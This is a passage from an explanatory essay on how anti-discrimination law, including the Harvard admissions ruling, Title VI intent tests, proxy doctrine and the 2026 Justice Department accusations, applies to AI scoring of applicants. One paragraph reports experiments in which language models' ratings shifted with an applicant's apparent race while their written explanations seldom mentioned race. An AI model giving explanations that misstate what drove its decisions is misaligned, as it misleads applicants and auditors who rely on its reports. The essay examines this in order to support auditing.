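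The First Circuit assumed that intentional discrimination can include a reader's stereotypes and other "less conscious" bias. An applicant may therefore have a claim if a biased reader takes half a point off their rating. If a college trains a model on that reader's ratings, the model may take off the same half point years later, when nobody involved holds the stereotype or knows about it. The applicant loses just as much, but it is much harder to say who discriminated.

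### Denials and explanations

Eighteen current and former Harvard employees testified at the trial, and the judge's belief in the admissions officers' denials that race affected their personal ratings carried great weight. A model's developer can testify about the choice of features and labels, but usually cannot say from personal knowledge why an applicant received a particular score. If a college used a model for the personal rating, it would have no admissions officer who could testify that race played no part in the ratings she gave.

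That loss may be smaller than it appears, because testimony also has weaknesses. The trial revealed that Harvard had changed its procedures to give officers more explicit guidance on using race, despite what the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts called "seemingly contradictory testimony by various witnesses." The judge ordered Harvard to produce more documents. Cross-examination is also better at exposing lies than biases the witness has never noticed.

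A language model can fluently explain why it gave a score, but its explanation can't replace testimony. In the hiring and admissions experiments described earlier, decisions changed with an applicant's apparent race, while the written reasoning seldom or never mentioned it. Human denials and model explanations are both unreliable reports of what caused a decision, but someone with access to the model can test its explanation by changing a detail, such as the applicant's apparent race, and running the file again.

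European law also has this problem, although it does not require intent. Judges consider, among other things, whether a protected trait played any part in the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. Weerts and colleagues point out that judges have answered this intuitively, so their decisions contain no clear test that anyone could apply to a machine.

### Running the same file again

An auditor can give a model two versions of an applicant's file that differ in one detail, such as her race, and compare the ratings, because the model keeps no memory of the first run unless someone supplies it. Harvard's committee could not vote again on an applicant as if her race were different, because its members would remember the real file and their first discussion of it.

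Having a model score the same file twice, with one detail changed, removes the main obstacle in the Harvard trial. The economists' regressions compared different applicants, and Harvard could answer that those applicants had written different essays. Here the essay and letters are the same both times. The difference in essays, d, is therefore zero in the formula for omitted-variable bias, b + c × d, leaving b, the effect of the changed detail. The comparison does not measure the effect of the other clues to race in the file.

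The advantage of being able to rerun a model depends on keeping it. An applicant who sues two years later needs the version that scored her, with the same prompt and settings, but a company that supplies a language model may have withdrawn it by then. Some language models also give slightly different scores to the same file each time, so an auditor has to average many runs. If the score came from comparing applicants with one another, reproducing it also requires the other applicants' files.

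Even a perfect rerun shows only how that one model scores an applicant. In the admissions experiment, adding a year of training data changed most applicants' scores. At a college where people make the final decision, an auditor can repeat only the scoring. The auditor can find that an altered name lowers an applicant's essay score by half a point, but not whether the committee would have admitted her with the extra half point.

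### One bias for every applicant

Juan Espinoza, Virginia Tech's head of enrollment, told Gecker that "the AI is consistent" and does not get tired or grumpy. Admissions staff have good reason to want consistency, since reviewers differ from one another and each reviewer's own judgments vary. *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening* (Keir, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model meant to reduce both problems, built from five years of applications from 22,258 applicants.

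A model's consistency also spreads bias evenly across the applicants it affects. Suppose four of a college's 40 readers take a point off every applicant from a certain group. If the college assigns files at random, one in ten of that group's applicants loses a point. A model trained on all the readers' ratings, with features that reveal the group almost perfectly, will take about a tenth of a point off every applicant in the group. The total loss is the same, but no applicant can avoid it by being assigned to a fairer reader.

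The even penalty is easier to find if an auditor has the model, because the score shifts by a tenth of a point each time the auditor changes the group in a file. The same average gap could be hard to detect among human ratings, which vary for many other reasons. The model's penalty is also easier to correct, since changing one model is faster than changing four people's habits.

A model's bias can do more harm than a single reader's if many colleges use the same model. An applicant to ten colleges, each with a one-in-ten chance of assigning her file to a reader prejudiced against her, can expect nine fair readings on average. If all ten colleges rely on one model that is biased against her, she gets none. Separate admissions offices also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same mistake about the same person.

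### Do algorithms make discrimination easier to detect?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that an algorithm can be more transparent than a person for the purpose of proving discrimination, even though it may be mathematically opaque. People often don't know why they made a decision, or won't admit it. Building an algorithm requires someone to specify which outcome to predict and which data to use, and with the right legal requirements, others can examine those choices and the resulting model.

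The argument works well for the kind of models that Lira and colleagues built. An investigator could inspect the labels, see who supplied them, check each group's ratings and find which words raised a score. For leadership, these words included "president" and "captain". The investigator could do this without relying on anyone to confess or to understand their own mind.

It works less well for a general language model that a college has prompted but not trained. The college did not choose the training data and usually cannot see them, and the model may not have been fitted to reproduce any past ratings. Its scoring rule is contained in billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of criteria. An auditor can still change a file and measure how the score changes, so it is easier to detect what affects the score than to inspect the reasons for it.

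Access is a separate obstacle, because a rejected applicant cannot run a college's model and generally does not know whether one scored her essay. UNC declined to comment to Gecker on how it uses its software. Unless a court or regulator orders disclosure, the college keeps the evidence that Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind, and it has the most to lose from releasing it.

Judge Burroughs distinguished what the statistics showed from why it had happened. Access to a model gives much better evidence of what happened, because it can establish that an applicant's apparent race changed her score. It may also explain how, if the labels turn out to be biased. But a plaintiff under Title VI must still prove that someone intended this, and access to the model does not establish that.

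Models may also help to examine human decisions. Harmeet Dhillon, who led the Justice Department's civil rights division until November 2026, said its staff were exploring the use of AI to analyze admissions data, but did not specify which tools they might use. She had opened more than 100 investigations into universities, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026).

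A model could score the essays and letters that the regressions at the Harvard trial left out. If Asian American applicants' essays really showed less of what readers wanted, adding those scores would shrink the unexplained gap. But a model with the same bias as Harvard's readers would also score the essays lower, so controlling for its scores would raise the same dispute as controlling for the personal rating.

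### Can a model reward courage and not race?

To follow Roberts's rule on essays, a model would have to credit what an applicant did, not the race or topic the essay mentions. Lira and colleagues' model, which used older technology, fell far short of this. It gave an extremely high score for prosocial purpose to the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter." It had learned to associate words about donating and children with helpfulness, and it did not account for "heroin" reversing the meaning. Today's language models are much better at following the events in an essay, but they also pick up more about the writer.

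A college can at least state what it wants in testable terms. For example, a student might write an essay about reporting a teacher's racist remarks although her friends advised her to keep quiet. The score should fall if she heard the remarks and did nothing. It should stay the same if the remarks were about another student's race, or if she reported a teacher for taking bribes at the same risk to herself. If a model gives the original essay an 8, the silent version a 6 and the bribery version a 7, its scores reflect her conduct but also include an extra point for the topic.

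Whether two students acted "at the same risk" is a matter of judgment that no test can settle. Reporting racism may take more courage than reporting bribery, since the student may expect more hostility and fewer allies. In that case, the extra point might be fair. People have to decide which situations are equally hard before they can say whether the model's scores are right, and reasonable readers will disagree.

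Human readers face the same task as a model, but their judgements are less likely to be checked. Harvard's readers could reward courage in one file and race in the next without noticing. Lira and colleagues found that admissions officers often disagreed about whether an essay showed perseverance. Their agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model can apply a definition of courage more consistently than that, but a person still has to provide the definition.

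### Does a model treat anyone as an individual?

A model scores an applicant using patterns in other people's records. Two applicants with identical features get identical scores, whatever else is true of them. Someone who asks to be judged on her own merits could reasonably object that she has received the average result of people who resemble her.

The usual reply is that human readers generalize too. An admissions officer who trusts a glowing letter does so because such letters have been reliable before. One who takes three years on a debating team as a sign of persistence is relying on what other debaters have been like. Readers need these generalizations to judge an applicant, because a file contains only signs of what the person is like.

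A human reader can notice when a generalization doesn't fit an applicant. If her grades collapsed in the year she cared for a sick brother, a reader who learns this can stop treating them as a sign of ability. Lira and colleagues warn that algorithms look for patterns and so are "blind to exceptions." This applies most to models with a fixed list of features. The models in the admissions experiment had no access to recommendation letters, so they could not consider anything that only a teacher had mentioned. If a teacher's letter mentions the sick brother, a current language model can read it and change its assessment, much as a person would.

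Danish universities offer a limited comparison because they rank most applicants by high school grades, but applicants can also compete in a second quota, where people assess them. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) reports that students admitted through the second quota had lower grades but graduated at higher rates. The assessors may have seen something that grades don't measure. However, these students were also older and had chosen the extra assessment, so their higher graduation rate could come from who applied.

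What a rating measures matters more here than whether a person or a model produces it. A model that rates how much leadership an essay shows is judging something the applicant did, and she can dispute the rating by pointing to the essay. A model that predicts graduation may lower her score because students from schools like hers often drop out for lack of money. The prediction may be accurate, but it penalizes her for other people's difficulties, and she can't rebut it with anything she wrote. Holistic review is supposed to consider each applicant as an individual, but a human reader who quietly doubts applicants from her school fails to do so just as much as the model does.

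## When does the law treat a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race?

A plaintiff who challenges a neutral criterion under the Equal Protection Clause or Title VI has to show that someone chose it, at least in part, for its effect on a racial group. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court set out how to prove this in cases about zoning and government jobs. Appeals courts now apply the same test to selective high schools and disagree about the results. The Justice Department has accused a growing number of universities of using neutral criteria to maintain racial preferences.

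### How courts infer intent

In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a developer wanted to build racially integrated housing for people with low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of about 64,000 residents were Black. The village refused to rezone the land for apartments. The Supreme Court ruled for the village because the developer had not proved that race was a motivating factor in the refusal.

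Officials seldom admit such a motive, so the Court listed evidence from which a judge may infer one. That evidence includes the size of the racial impact, the history behind the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from the usual procedure or criteria, and what officials said at the time. If the plaintiff proves that race was a motivating factor, the defendant can win by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway.

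A scoring model's development records can contain the same kinds of evidence. Suppose a college's developers looked at the racial breakdown of a model's top-ranked applicants and added a neighborhood feature the next day, without checking whether it improved the predictions. The timing and the skipped check would count against the college, as would an email complaining that the first list had the wrong mix.

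*Feeney* requires that a decision be made "because of" a disparity, not merely "in spite of" it, so knowing about the disparity is not enough. The Massachusetts legislators in that case knew that their preference for veterans would mostly help men, who made up more than 98% of the state's veterans. But they had an ordinary reason to reward military service, and their rule also shut out many men who had never served.

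Courts can sometimes infer a discriminatory purpose from the criterion itself. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), abortion clinics argued that protesters who blocked their doors were acting out of hostility to women. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, accepted that a judge can presume such a motive when people target an activity that only or mostly one group engages in and that it would be irrational to object to. "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews," he wrote. But he did not apply this presumption to opponents of abortion, because he found that people have common and respectable reasons for opposing it.

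The yarmulke tax counts as a tax on Jews both because nearly everyone who pays it is Jewish and because nobody can think of another reason to tax skullcaps. The veterans' preference also correlated strongly with sex, but there was a good reason for the policy. Fagan concludes more generally that a decision-maker can hardly claim to be using a variable innocently if it correlates strongly and conspicuously with race but does little to achieve a lawful goal.

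If an admissions officer wrote a rule deducting a point from applicants who sang in a gospel choir, a judge could treat it much like a tax on yarmulkes and presume an intent to disfavor Black applicants. A model trained on biased ratings might apply the same penalty without anyone having targeted gospel singers. The presumption of intent would then apply most naturally to a person who found the penalty and decided to keep it.

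### Selective high schools

Most recent rulings on neutral criteria concern selective public high schools. In 2020 the school board of Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the entrance exam for Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology (TJ) and reserved places for the top 1.5% of eighth graders at each public middle school. For the remaining places, evaluators gave credit for factors such as poverty, learning English as a second language and attending a middle school that had sent few students to TJ. They did not see applicants' names or race.

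Asian American students received about 73% of the offers in the last year of the old system and about 54% in the first year of the new one. The Coalition for TJ, a group of parents and others, sued. A district judge found that the board had engaged in racial balancing, but the Fourth Circuit reversed, two to one, in May 2023, five weeks before the Supreme Court decided the Harvard case.

The appeals judges disagreed partly about how to measure disparate impact. The majority saw none, because Asian Americans' share of the offers was higher than their share of the applicants, which was about 49%. The dissenting judge compared their share of the offers with their share the year before and found that it had fallen steeply. The majority also found no evidence that the board had wanted to harm Asian Americans, as opposed to widening access for others.

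The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented and gave the example of a high school where 15% of the students but 10 of the 12 basketball players are Black. The principal tells the coach to replace some of the Black players with white players, and the coach removes five under a pretext, such as a rule reserving places on the team for each middle school. Black students still make up 42% of the team, well above their 15% share of the school, so under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning the rule had no disparate impact on them.

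Alito's example exposes a flaw in using the applicant pool as the only standard, since an institution could then deliberately reduce a successful group to its proportional share. But comparing the results with the previous year's treats the old racial mix as correct, even if the old exam measured talent badly, and makes almost any reform suspect. Alito's principal had also openly ordered the coach to use race, which plaintiffs usually have trouble proving.

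The next case came from Boston, which suspended the entrance exam for its three selective public schools during the pandemic. The city gave a fifth of the places to the students with the best grades citywide and divided the rest among zip codes. Starting with the poorest zip code, it gave each one's places to the students there with the best grades. The combined share of places going to white and Asian American students fell from about 61% to 49%. The First Circuit upheld the plan in December 2023, after the Harvard ruling, because those students' share of places was still larger than their share of the city's school-age children. The court upheld it even though school committee members had disparaged white residents of one neighborhood in messages.

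In December 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear that case too, and Alito and Thomas dissented again. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the refusal because Boston had since replaced the plan, but he said he shared many of Alito's concerns and warned lower courts not to take the refusal as approval. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the rulings on TJ and Boston bind only the courts in those two circuits.

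Other appeals courts have been more receptive to such claims. New York City reserved some places at its specialized high schools for disadvantaged students who had narrowly missed the required exam score. In 2018 it limited these places to students from middle schools with high poverty rates, which excluded poor students at some schools with many Asian Americans. In 2024 the Second Circuit held that if the city acted with a discriminatory motive, plaintiffs need only show that the policy hurt some individuals, not that Asian Americans as a group received fewer places.

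The latest of these rulings involves a neutral rule that a computer applied. In 2021 Philadelphia stopped letting principals choose students for its selective high schools and switched to a computerized lottery among qualified applicants, with a preference for those from six zip codes. According to Legal Newsline, none of the six had a population more than 44.7% white. The share of selected students who were Black or Latino rose from 33.8% to 52%. Three parents, whose children are Black, white and biracial, sued.

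The district judge, Chad Kenney, ruled against the parents in 2024 without a trial. He reasoned that moving to an objective system to guard against racial bias is the opposite of a discriminatory motive (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). On February 2, 2026, the Third Circuit reversed his ruling in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*. Hardiman (2026), writing for the court, concluded that the parents had enough evidence for a factfinder to decide the case. Much of that evidence was officials' public and private statements. He wrote that a factfinder could infer from these that the district meant to change the schools' racial composition and succeeded (quoted in NextShark, *Appeals court revives suit over Philadelphia's ZIP code-based school admissions*).

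The Third Circuit held that a factfinder could conclude that the zip codes were an unlawful proxy, but it did not find that they were, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains in *Third Circuit Finds Zip Codes May Be Impermissible Proxy for Race*. Plaintiffs in such cases must prove both a discriminatory purpose and an impact. Ogletree Deakins also notes that the ruling deepens the disagreement among appeals courts about how to measure impact, which makes Supreme Court review more likely.

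This disagreement matters whenever a college replaces one version of a scoring model with another. Suppose the new version gives a group fewer places than the old one did, but the group's share of places is still larger than its share of applicants. The Fourth Circuit's comparison would show no impact, whatever the developers intended. In the Second Circuit, proof of a racial motive and one applicant who lost a place because of the change could be enough. In every circuit, the developers' reason for changing the model would be central evidence.

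### The Justice Department's accusations

The Justice Department gave its view of proxies in guidance issued on July 30, 2025, for organizations that receive federal money. Under the guidance, a neutral criterion is unlawful if an organization selects it because it correlates with a protected trait, or uses it with the intent to help or harm people based on that trait. The examples include recruiting in places chosen mainly for their racial composition, and asking for "lived experience" or accounts of overcoming obstacles in ways that favor a particular race.

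The definition is close to the Supreme Court's intent test, but the examples are close to a practice Roberts expressly allowed, that of considering what applicants write about race in their own lives. The guidance is also non-binding, as the law firm Debevoise notes in *Key Takeaways* (2025). A university can disagree with it, but doing so is risky for one that depends on federal grants.

In 2026 the department began applying this view to professional schools. The Justice Department (2026) wrote to Yale's lawyers on May 14 that the medical school had intentionally discriminated in favor of Black and Hispanic applicants in the classes entering in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department (2026) made the same accusation against Duke University's law school on August 6. The letters are accusations, not court judgments. Under Title VI, the department must notify a school and seek voluntary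 compliance before going to court.

Some of the documents cited in the Yale letter are stronger evidence than others. Three months after the Supreme Court's ruling, an admissions coordinator circulated an Association of American Medical Colleges chart of holistic review factors that still listed race and national origin. A presentation at an admissions committee retreat discussed how medical schools elsewhere had increased minority enrollment by race-neutral means, and the department called this a roadmap for using proxies. The department also cited a slide bearing only the words "Admissions post-SCOTUS" and inferred that staff had received spoken instructions to use race, though the slide is very weak evidence of what anyone said.

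At Duke, the department argued that the school had used facts about applicants' backgrounds as "material race-related proxies," though it acknowledged that under Duke's published policy reviewers do not see applicants' race. Reviewers tagged the answers to short essay questions, including one labeled "Diversity/Services", and considered whether applicants with weaker academic records were first-generation students, whose parents had not graduated from college. The department also mentioned federal Pell grants for low-income students.

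The best evidence for that claim is internal correspondence. In 2023, Duke administrators discussed favoring applicants committed to the rule of law and democratic institutions, thereby "possibly helping our diversity goals." The dean of the law school pledged to work even harder to recruit and admit a racially diverse class. Under *Arlington Heights*, a court could treat such messages as evidence of why the school chose its criteria.

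But the department also quoted Duke's policy of letting reviewers weigh what applicants write about the effect of race on their lives, "be it through discrimination, inspiration, or otherwise." Those words come from Roberts's opinion. The department even cited the admissions dean's stated aim of developing "effective race-neutral admissions policies." That aim is evidence of a violation only if the law forbids schools to pursue diversity by neutral means, and the appeals courts have not agreed on whether it does.

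Duke said it was reviewing the Justice Department's letter and intended to comply with the law in keeping with its academic mission, according to the Associated Press' *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026). The department was seeking a settlement. Yale's president said the university was negotiating a possible resolution, according to ABC News' *Yale faces backlash for talks with the Justice Department regarding its admissions* (2026). Peck-Suzuki (2026), in *Yale community mobilizes against reported Justice Dept. settlement*, described opposition within the university to a deal.

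Balls & Strikes' *Trump DOJ* (2026) notes that the department had reached the same conclusion about the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles, about a week before it wrote to Yale. The commentary accuses the administration of treating the mere presence of students of color as proof of discrimination. The department also accused Berkeley's law school of favoring Black applicants, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Berkeley Law Is Racially Biased In Admissions*. By the end of August it had also accused George Washington University, the most recent entry in Higher Ed Dive's *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in admissions* (2026).

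In October 2026 UNC settled a federal investigation by agreeing not to use race as a factor in admissions, and it kept its federal funding, according to Law360's *UNC Settles Fed Probe Over Admissions, Antisemitism*. *Tracking the Trump administration's deals with colleges* (Unglesbee, Spitalniak and Schwartz, 2025, since updated) lists UNC as the seventh college to settle with the administration. Settlements like this end a dispute without a court deciding which neutral criteria are lawful.

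### Odds, probabilities and missing factors

According to the Yale letter, a Black applicant had "as much as 29 times higher odds" of getting an interview than an Asian applicant with similar academic credentials. In the Duke letter, the department put a Black applicant's probability of admission in 2025 at roughly 3.5 times that of a similar Asian applicant. The two figures are not comparable, because odds and probability are different quantities.

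If p is the probability of an interview, the odds are p/(1 − p). Someone with a 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, meaning one interview for every four rejections. Multiplying the odds by 29 has very different effects depending on the starting point:

| Asian applicant's chance of an interview | Black applicant's chance at 29 times the odds | Ratio of the two chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.7% | 22.7 |
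| 5% | 60.4% | 12.1 |
| 20% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 96.7% | 1.9 |

So "29 times the odds" could mean that one applicant is 23 times as likely as the other to get an interview, or less than twice as likely, depending on the baseline chance of an interview, which the department did not state. Analysts often report odds because a logistic regression produces them directly. Its weighted sum, z, is the natural logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by 29 adds ln(29), or about 3.4, to z, which is a very large weight. But the phrase "as much as" suggests that 29 is the highest of several estimates.

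A ratio of probabilities is easier to interpret than a ratio of odds. If an Asian applicant has a 10% chance of admission and a Black applicant's probability is 3.5 times as high, the Black applicant has a 35% chance. The odds in that example differ by a factor of 4.8.

Both letters also compare median test scores. Among students Yale admitted for 2025, the median score on the MCAT, the medical school entrance exam, was 518 (95th percentile) for Black students and 524 (100th percentile) for Asian and white students. A gap like this can appear even if a school applies one standard to everyone. For example, if a school admits every applicant who scores at least 515, and more of one group's applicants score far above 515, that group's admitted students will have a higher median.

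Duke's scores are harder to explain that way. The median LSAT (law school entrance exam) score was 168 or 169 for the Asian applicants it rejected in 2024 and 2025, and 164 or 166 for the Black applicants it admitted. No single cut-off could produce that result. Duke therefore did not choose students by test scores alone, but no school with holistic review claims to do that.

The other factors the schools considered are therefore crucial. The Duke model, as the department described it, accounted only for LSAT score, undergraduate grades and race. The economists at the Harvard trial controlled for many more factors and still disagreed. The Yale comparison likewise held only academic credentials constant. Neither the Duke nor the Yale analysis would account for essays, recommendation letters, work experience or first-generation status.

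Suppose a law school ignores race but favors first-generation students. Among applicants with the same grades and scores, it admits 40% of first-generation students and 10% of everyone else. If 60% of the Black applicants in this group and 10% of the Asian applicants are first-generation, the school admits 28% of the Black applicants (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%) and 13% of the Asian applicants (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10%). In a model that includes only grades, scores and race, being Black rather than Asian would appear to make admission 2.2 times as likely.

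A yes-or-no factor can account for a ratio of 3.5 by itself only if it is at least 3.5 times as common among the Black applicants and makes admission at least 3.5 times as likely. First-generation status seems unlikely to meet both conditions, though several factors together could more easily account for the ratio. The department said that the preferences it found at Duke "cannot not be explained by race-neutral considerations," evidently meaning that they cannot be, but a model that omits those considerations can't establish that.

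The department's two theories about Duke are also somewhat at odds. If first-generation status and essay tags were effective proxies for race, adding them to the model should shrink the racial gap. If the gap remained, the proxies could not have produced it, and the department would need to show how reviewers who did not see applicants' race had favored one race anyway. Adding the missing factors would therefore help separate the two accusations. But even if they explained the whole gap, that would not show why Duke had chosen them.

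For Yale, the department relied partly on the lack of change to infer that the school was still using race. The gaps between the admitted groups were about the same after the Supreme Court's ruling as before, and Yale had argued in a joint brief to the Court that no workable neutral alternative would produce the diversity it needed. The inference is reasonable, since a school that stops using an important factor should usually see different results. But the department also accused Yale of switching to proxies, which would explain stable results without any direct use of race.

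### The UC Davis scale

The Yale presentation on race-neutral admissions ended with the example of the medical school at the University of California, Davis. California voters banned racial preferences at public universities in 1996. The school now rates each applicant's disadvantage on a scale from 0 to 99, based on factors such as family income and parents' education, and considers that score along with grades and test scores. According to the Justice Department's letter, the presentation described how "double adjusting" the bonus for disadvantage had raised the figure for underrepresented minorities from 10.7% to 22.7%.

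This is the closest human equivalent to a developer tuning a model's weights to get a racial result. The bonus works like a weight in a weighted sum. The calculation doesn't use anyone's race, but raising the weight changes the racial mix of those admitted.

In an invented example, a school has 1,000 applicants for 100 places. Of these, 200 belong to underrepresented minorities, and half of those are disadvantaged, compared with a fifth of the other 800. Within each row below, an applicant's chance of admission does not depend on race.

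| | Without a bonus | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of admission if disadvantaged | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of admission if not | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| Minority students admitted | 17 | 26 |
| Disadvantaged students admitted from other groups | 8 | 32 |

The bonus raises the number of minority students by about half. But most of the disadvantaged students it helps admit come from other groups, because disadvantage is only a weak proxy for race in this pool. Only 100 of the 260 disadvantaged applicants belong to a minority, so the school could not use this bonus to raise the minority share much above 38%, even if it gave every place to a disadvantaged applicant.

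Under *Feeney*, whether the bonus is lawful depends on how the school decided how many points to give. The school might have found that disadvantaged applicants do better in medical school than their test scores predict, and set the bonus to correct for that. Or it might have tried bonuses of 5, 10 and 15 points and kept the one that gave it 26 minority students. The formula and the admitted class could be the same in both cases, but in the second the school chose the size of the bonus because of race.

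*Arlington Heights* would still let the school argue that it would have chosen the same bonus even without a racial purpose. That defense is hard to assess when a committee chose the number in an unrecorded discussion. It can be much easier to assess for a model when there is a record of each set of weights the developers tried and the results they looked at before choosing one. If they checked only the racial mix after each change, the defense will probably fail.

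The presentation shows that someone at Yale was interested in the Davis method. The department concluded from the admissions data that Yale had taken "a similar approach", but median scores by race aren't enough to determine whether Yale gave a bonus for disadvantage, or how large it was. Comparing disadvantaged applicants of different races would be more informative. If Yale had copied Davis and otherwise ignored race, disadvantaged white and Black applicants with similar files should have had similar chances of admission.

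### May a school want diversity and use neutral means to get it?

These disputes reflect a disagreement about ends and means. Suppose Duke had a scoring model that gave every first-generation applicant an extra 0.4 points, regardless of race, but Duke chose this feature partly to enroll more Black and Hispanic students.

The law professor Sonja Starr defends such policies in *The Magnet School Wars and the Future of Colorblindness* (2024). She argues that the law has required colorblind means, so that no institution treats an individual differently because of race, but has long allowed institutions to care about the racial effects of what they do. Deborah Hellman's *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (2024) also defends using neutral criteria to pursue diversity. Under this approach, the 0.4 points for first-generation status would be lawful because the criterion is neutral and the school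 applies it equally to everyone.

The main objection is that *Feeney* and *Arlington Heights* also concern neutral rules. On this view, if a zoning decision can be unlawful because it is meant to exclude Black residents, a first-generation bonus must also be unlawful if it is meant to admit fewer Asian Americans. Defenders can answer that a school that wants more Black students does not necessarily want fewer Asian Americans, even if it foresees that result. The Fourth Circuit reasoned similarly about TJ. But Roberts's argument that admissions are zero-sum weakens this answer, because it implies that a benefit to one group burdens the others.

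Fagan uses a comparison that Hellman also discusses. One bomber attacks a munitions factory, foreseeing that 100 civilians will die, while another sets out to kill 100 civilians. Many people judge the second bomber more harshly. Fagan thinks a lawmaker concerned with social welfare should instead ask whether a more precise weapon could destroy the factory and kill only 50. For proxies, this means looking for the model that achieves a lawful goal with the least indirect discrimination, whatever its designer intended.

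Fagan proposes three tests. The strictest would prohibit any proxy that is a perfect or nearly perfect substitute for a protected trait. He imagines a college where 20% of applicants come from high schools so segregated that attending one reveals an applicant's race. If the college knows this and the high school affects its decisions, he thinks the law could treat its use as intentional discrimination. He would probably apply the rule even if only 100 out of 40,000 applicants came from such schools, since every place they gain or lose affects someone else. The first-generation feature would pass this test easily, because many first-generation students are white or Asian American.

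For imperfect proxies, which are far more common, Fagan would compare whole models by their total proxy power, meaning how much of the outcome a protected trait indirectly explains. In his example, which uses invented figures, two models predict loan repayment with 95% accuracy. One uses credit score, income and age, and has a proxy power for race of 0.08. The other uses a customer's digital footprint, such as the type of phone and the time of day, and has a proxy power of 0.05. By this measure, the lender should use the second model. Fagan took the idea from a study of about 250,000 purchases from an online shop in Germany, where 2.14% of customers on mobile phones defaulted, compared with 0.74% of those on desktop computers.

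This test would compare Duke's hypothetical model with one that left out first-generation status or used family income instead. If both predicted success in law school equally well, the school would have to use the one with less proxy power, even if the school had added first-generation status for an innocent reason. The comparison gives no clear answer when the model with less proxy power is also slightly less accurate, so Fagan suggests a cap on proxy power for such cases, which lawmakers could set and adjust over time. With a cap of 0.06, the school would have to replace a model at 0.08 with one at 0.05, even if the second were slightly less accurate.

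These tests don't require proof of what a designer intended, but they depend on measuring proxy power correctly. One of Fagan's methods is to add race to a model and see how much more of the variation in the outcome the model then explains. If the digital-footprint model explains 65% of the variation in repayment without race and 70% with it, he puts its proxy power at 5%. Fagan warns that this method can be inaccurate, and it fails in his own example of the divorced borrowers. Name changes and joint accounts already explained all the variation in defaults, so adding marital status could not explain any more. The method would give that model a proxy power of zero, even though every variable in it is a proxy.

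The method fails because it measures what race would add to the features, and race adds nothing when the features already include a perfect proxy for it. Fagan also suggests multiplying each feature's correlation with race by its importance to the prediction and adding up the results. That would catch the bank's two features, but it would miss features that reveal a trait only in combination, like city and home language in the Lisbon and Boston example.

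Courts have not adopted Fagan's tests, which fit disparate-impact law much better than the intent test that applies to Title VI suits. High proxy power could still be useful evidence of intent.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that all such measures have a deeper problem, because no technical definition can settle what counts as a racial proxy. Judges have never agreed on a definition. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let only descendants of people living in Hawaii in 1778 vote for a state agency's trustees. Hawaii pointed out that ancestry and race did not match. A mostly white person with a single ancestor there in 1778 could vote, while someone of wholly Polynesian descent might not qualify. The Court still called ancestry a proxy for race.

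Justice Thomas joined that opinion, yet in the Harvard case he described "freedmen" as a formally race-neutral category because not all Black Americans had been enslaved. The imperfect match with race helped to make that category neutral, although a similar mismatch did not prevent the category in the other case from being racial. The article concludes that judges rely on intuitions about race that they seldom explain, and that programmers now do the same when they decide which features to delete.

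The Justice Department treats first-generation status as a racial proxy at Duke because it is commonly correlated with race. Sotomayor's dissent in the Harvard case, however, listed whether an applicant's parents went to college among the race-neutral factors that universities may still consider. The two sides could agree on the exact correlation and still disagree about whether the criterion is a proxy, because they disagree about which goals a school may pursue.

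Even after a court has decided which purposes are unlawful, it still needs to measure how strongly a feature predicts race and how much it affects the score. But somebody has to make that decision first, and legislatures can do so more openly than programmers. In 1981 a federal court rejected a Black woman's claim that American Airlines had discriminated by forbidding her cornrows, although she argued that the hairstyle was closely associated with African American culture. In 2019 California banned discrimination based on such hairstyles, and other states have done the same.

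## Does the ruling reach AI scoring in hiring, lending and housing?

The Harvard ruling directly governs only institutions subject to the Equal Protection Clause or Title VI. These are public bodies, such as a state university or a city police department, and private organizations that take federal money, such as Harvard. Separate statutes govern other employers, lenders and landlords. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers lenders, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers landlords, home sellers and mortgage lenders.

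An organization may fall under different laws for different decisions. When a private university with federal grants admits students, Title VI applies. When it hires staff, Title VII usually applies instead, because Title VI covers employment only if creating jobs is a main purpose of the federal aid.

The ruling can still influence cases under the other statutes, since all of them forbid disparate treatment. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in his concurrence that Title VII protects individuals in much the same terms as Title VI. But the Supreme Court has allowed private employers some voluntary affirmative action since *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), and the Harvard ruling did not overturn that decision.

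Disparate impact matters more for a scoring model that nobody designed to discriminate. Private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate impact claims under Title VI, but they can under some of the other statutes.

### What disparate-impact claims rest on

A president can have agencies repeal their own regulations, but cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. Disparate-impact claims are therefore more secure when they rest on a statute or a Supreme Court decision than when they rest only on a regulation.

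| Law | Covers | Source of disparate-impact claims | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | Supreme Court decision (1971), then statute (1991) | Claims remain, with little federal support |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans | Supreme Court decision (2015) | Claims remain; the housing department has proposed repealing its rules on them |
| ECOA | All credit | Regulation (1977) and lower-court decisions | Regulation repealed from July 21, 2026; the Supreme Court has never decided the question |
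| Title VI | Recipients of federal funds | Agency regulations | No private claims since 2001; several agencies have repealed their regulations |

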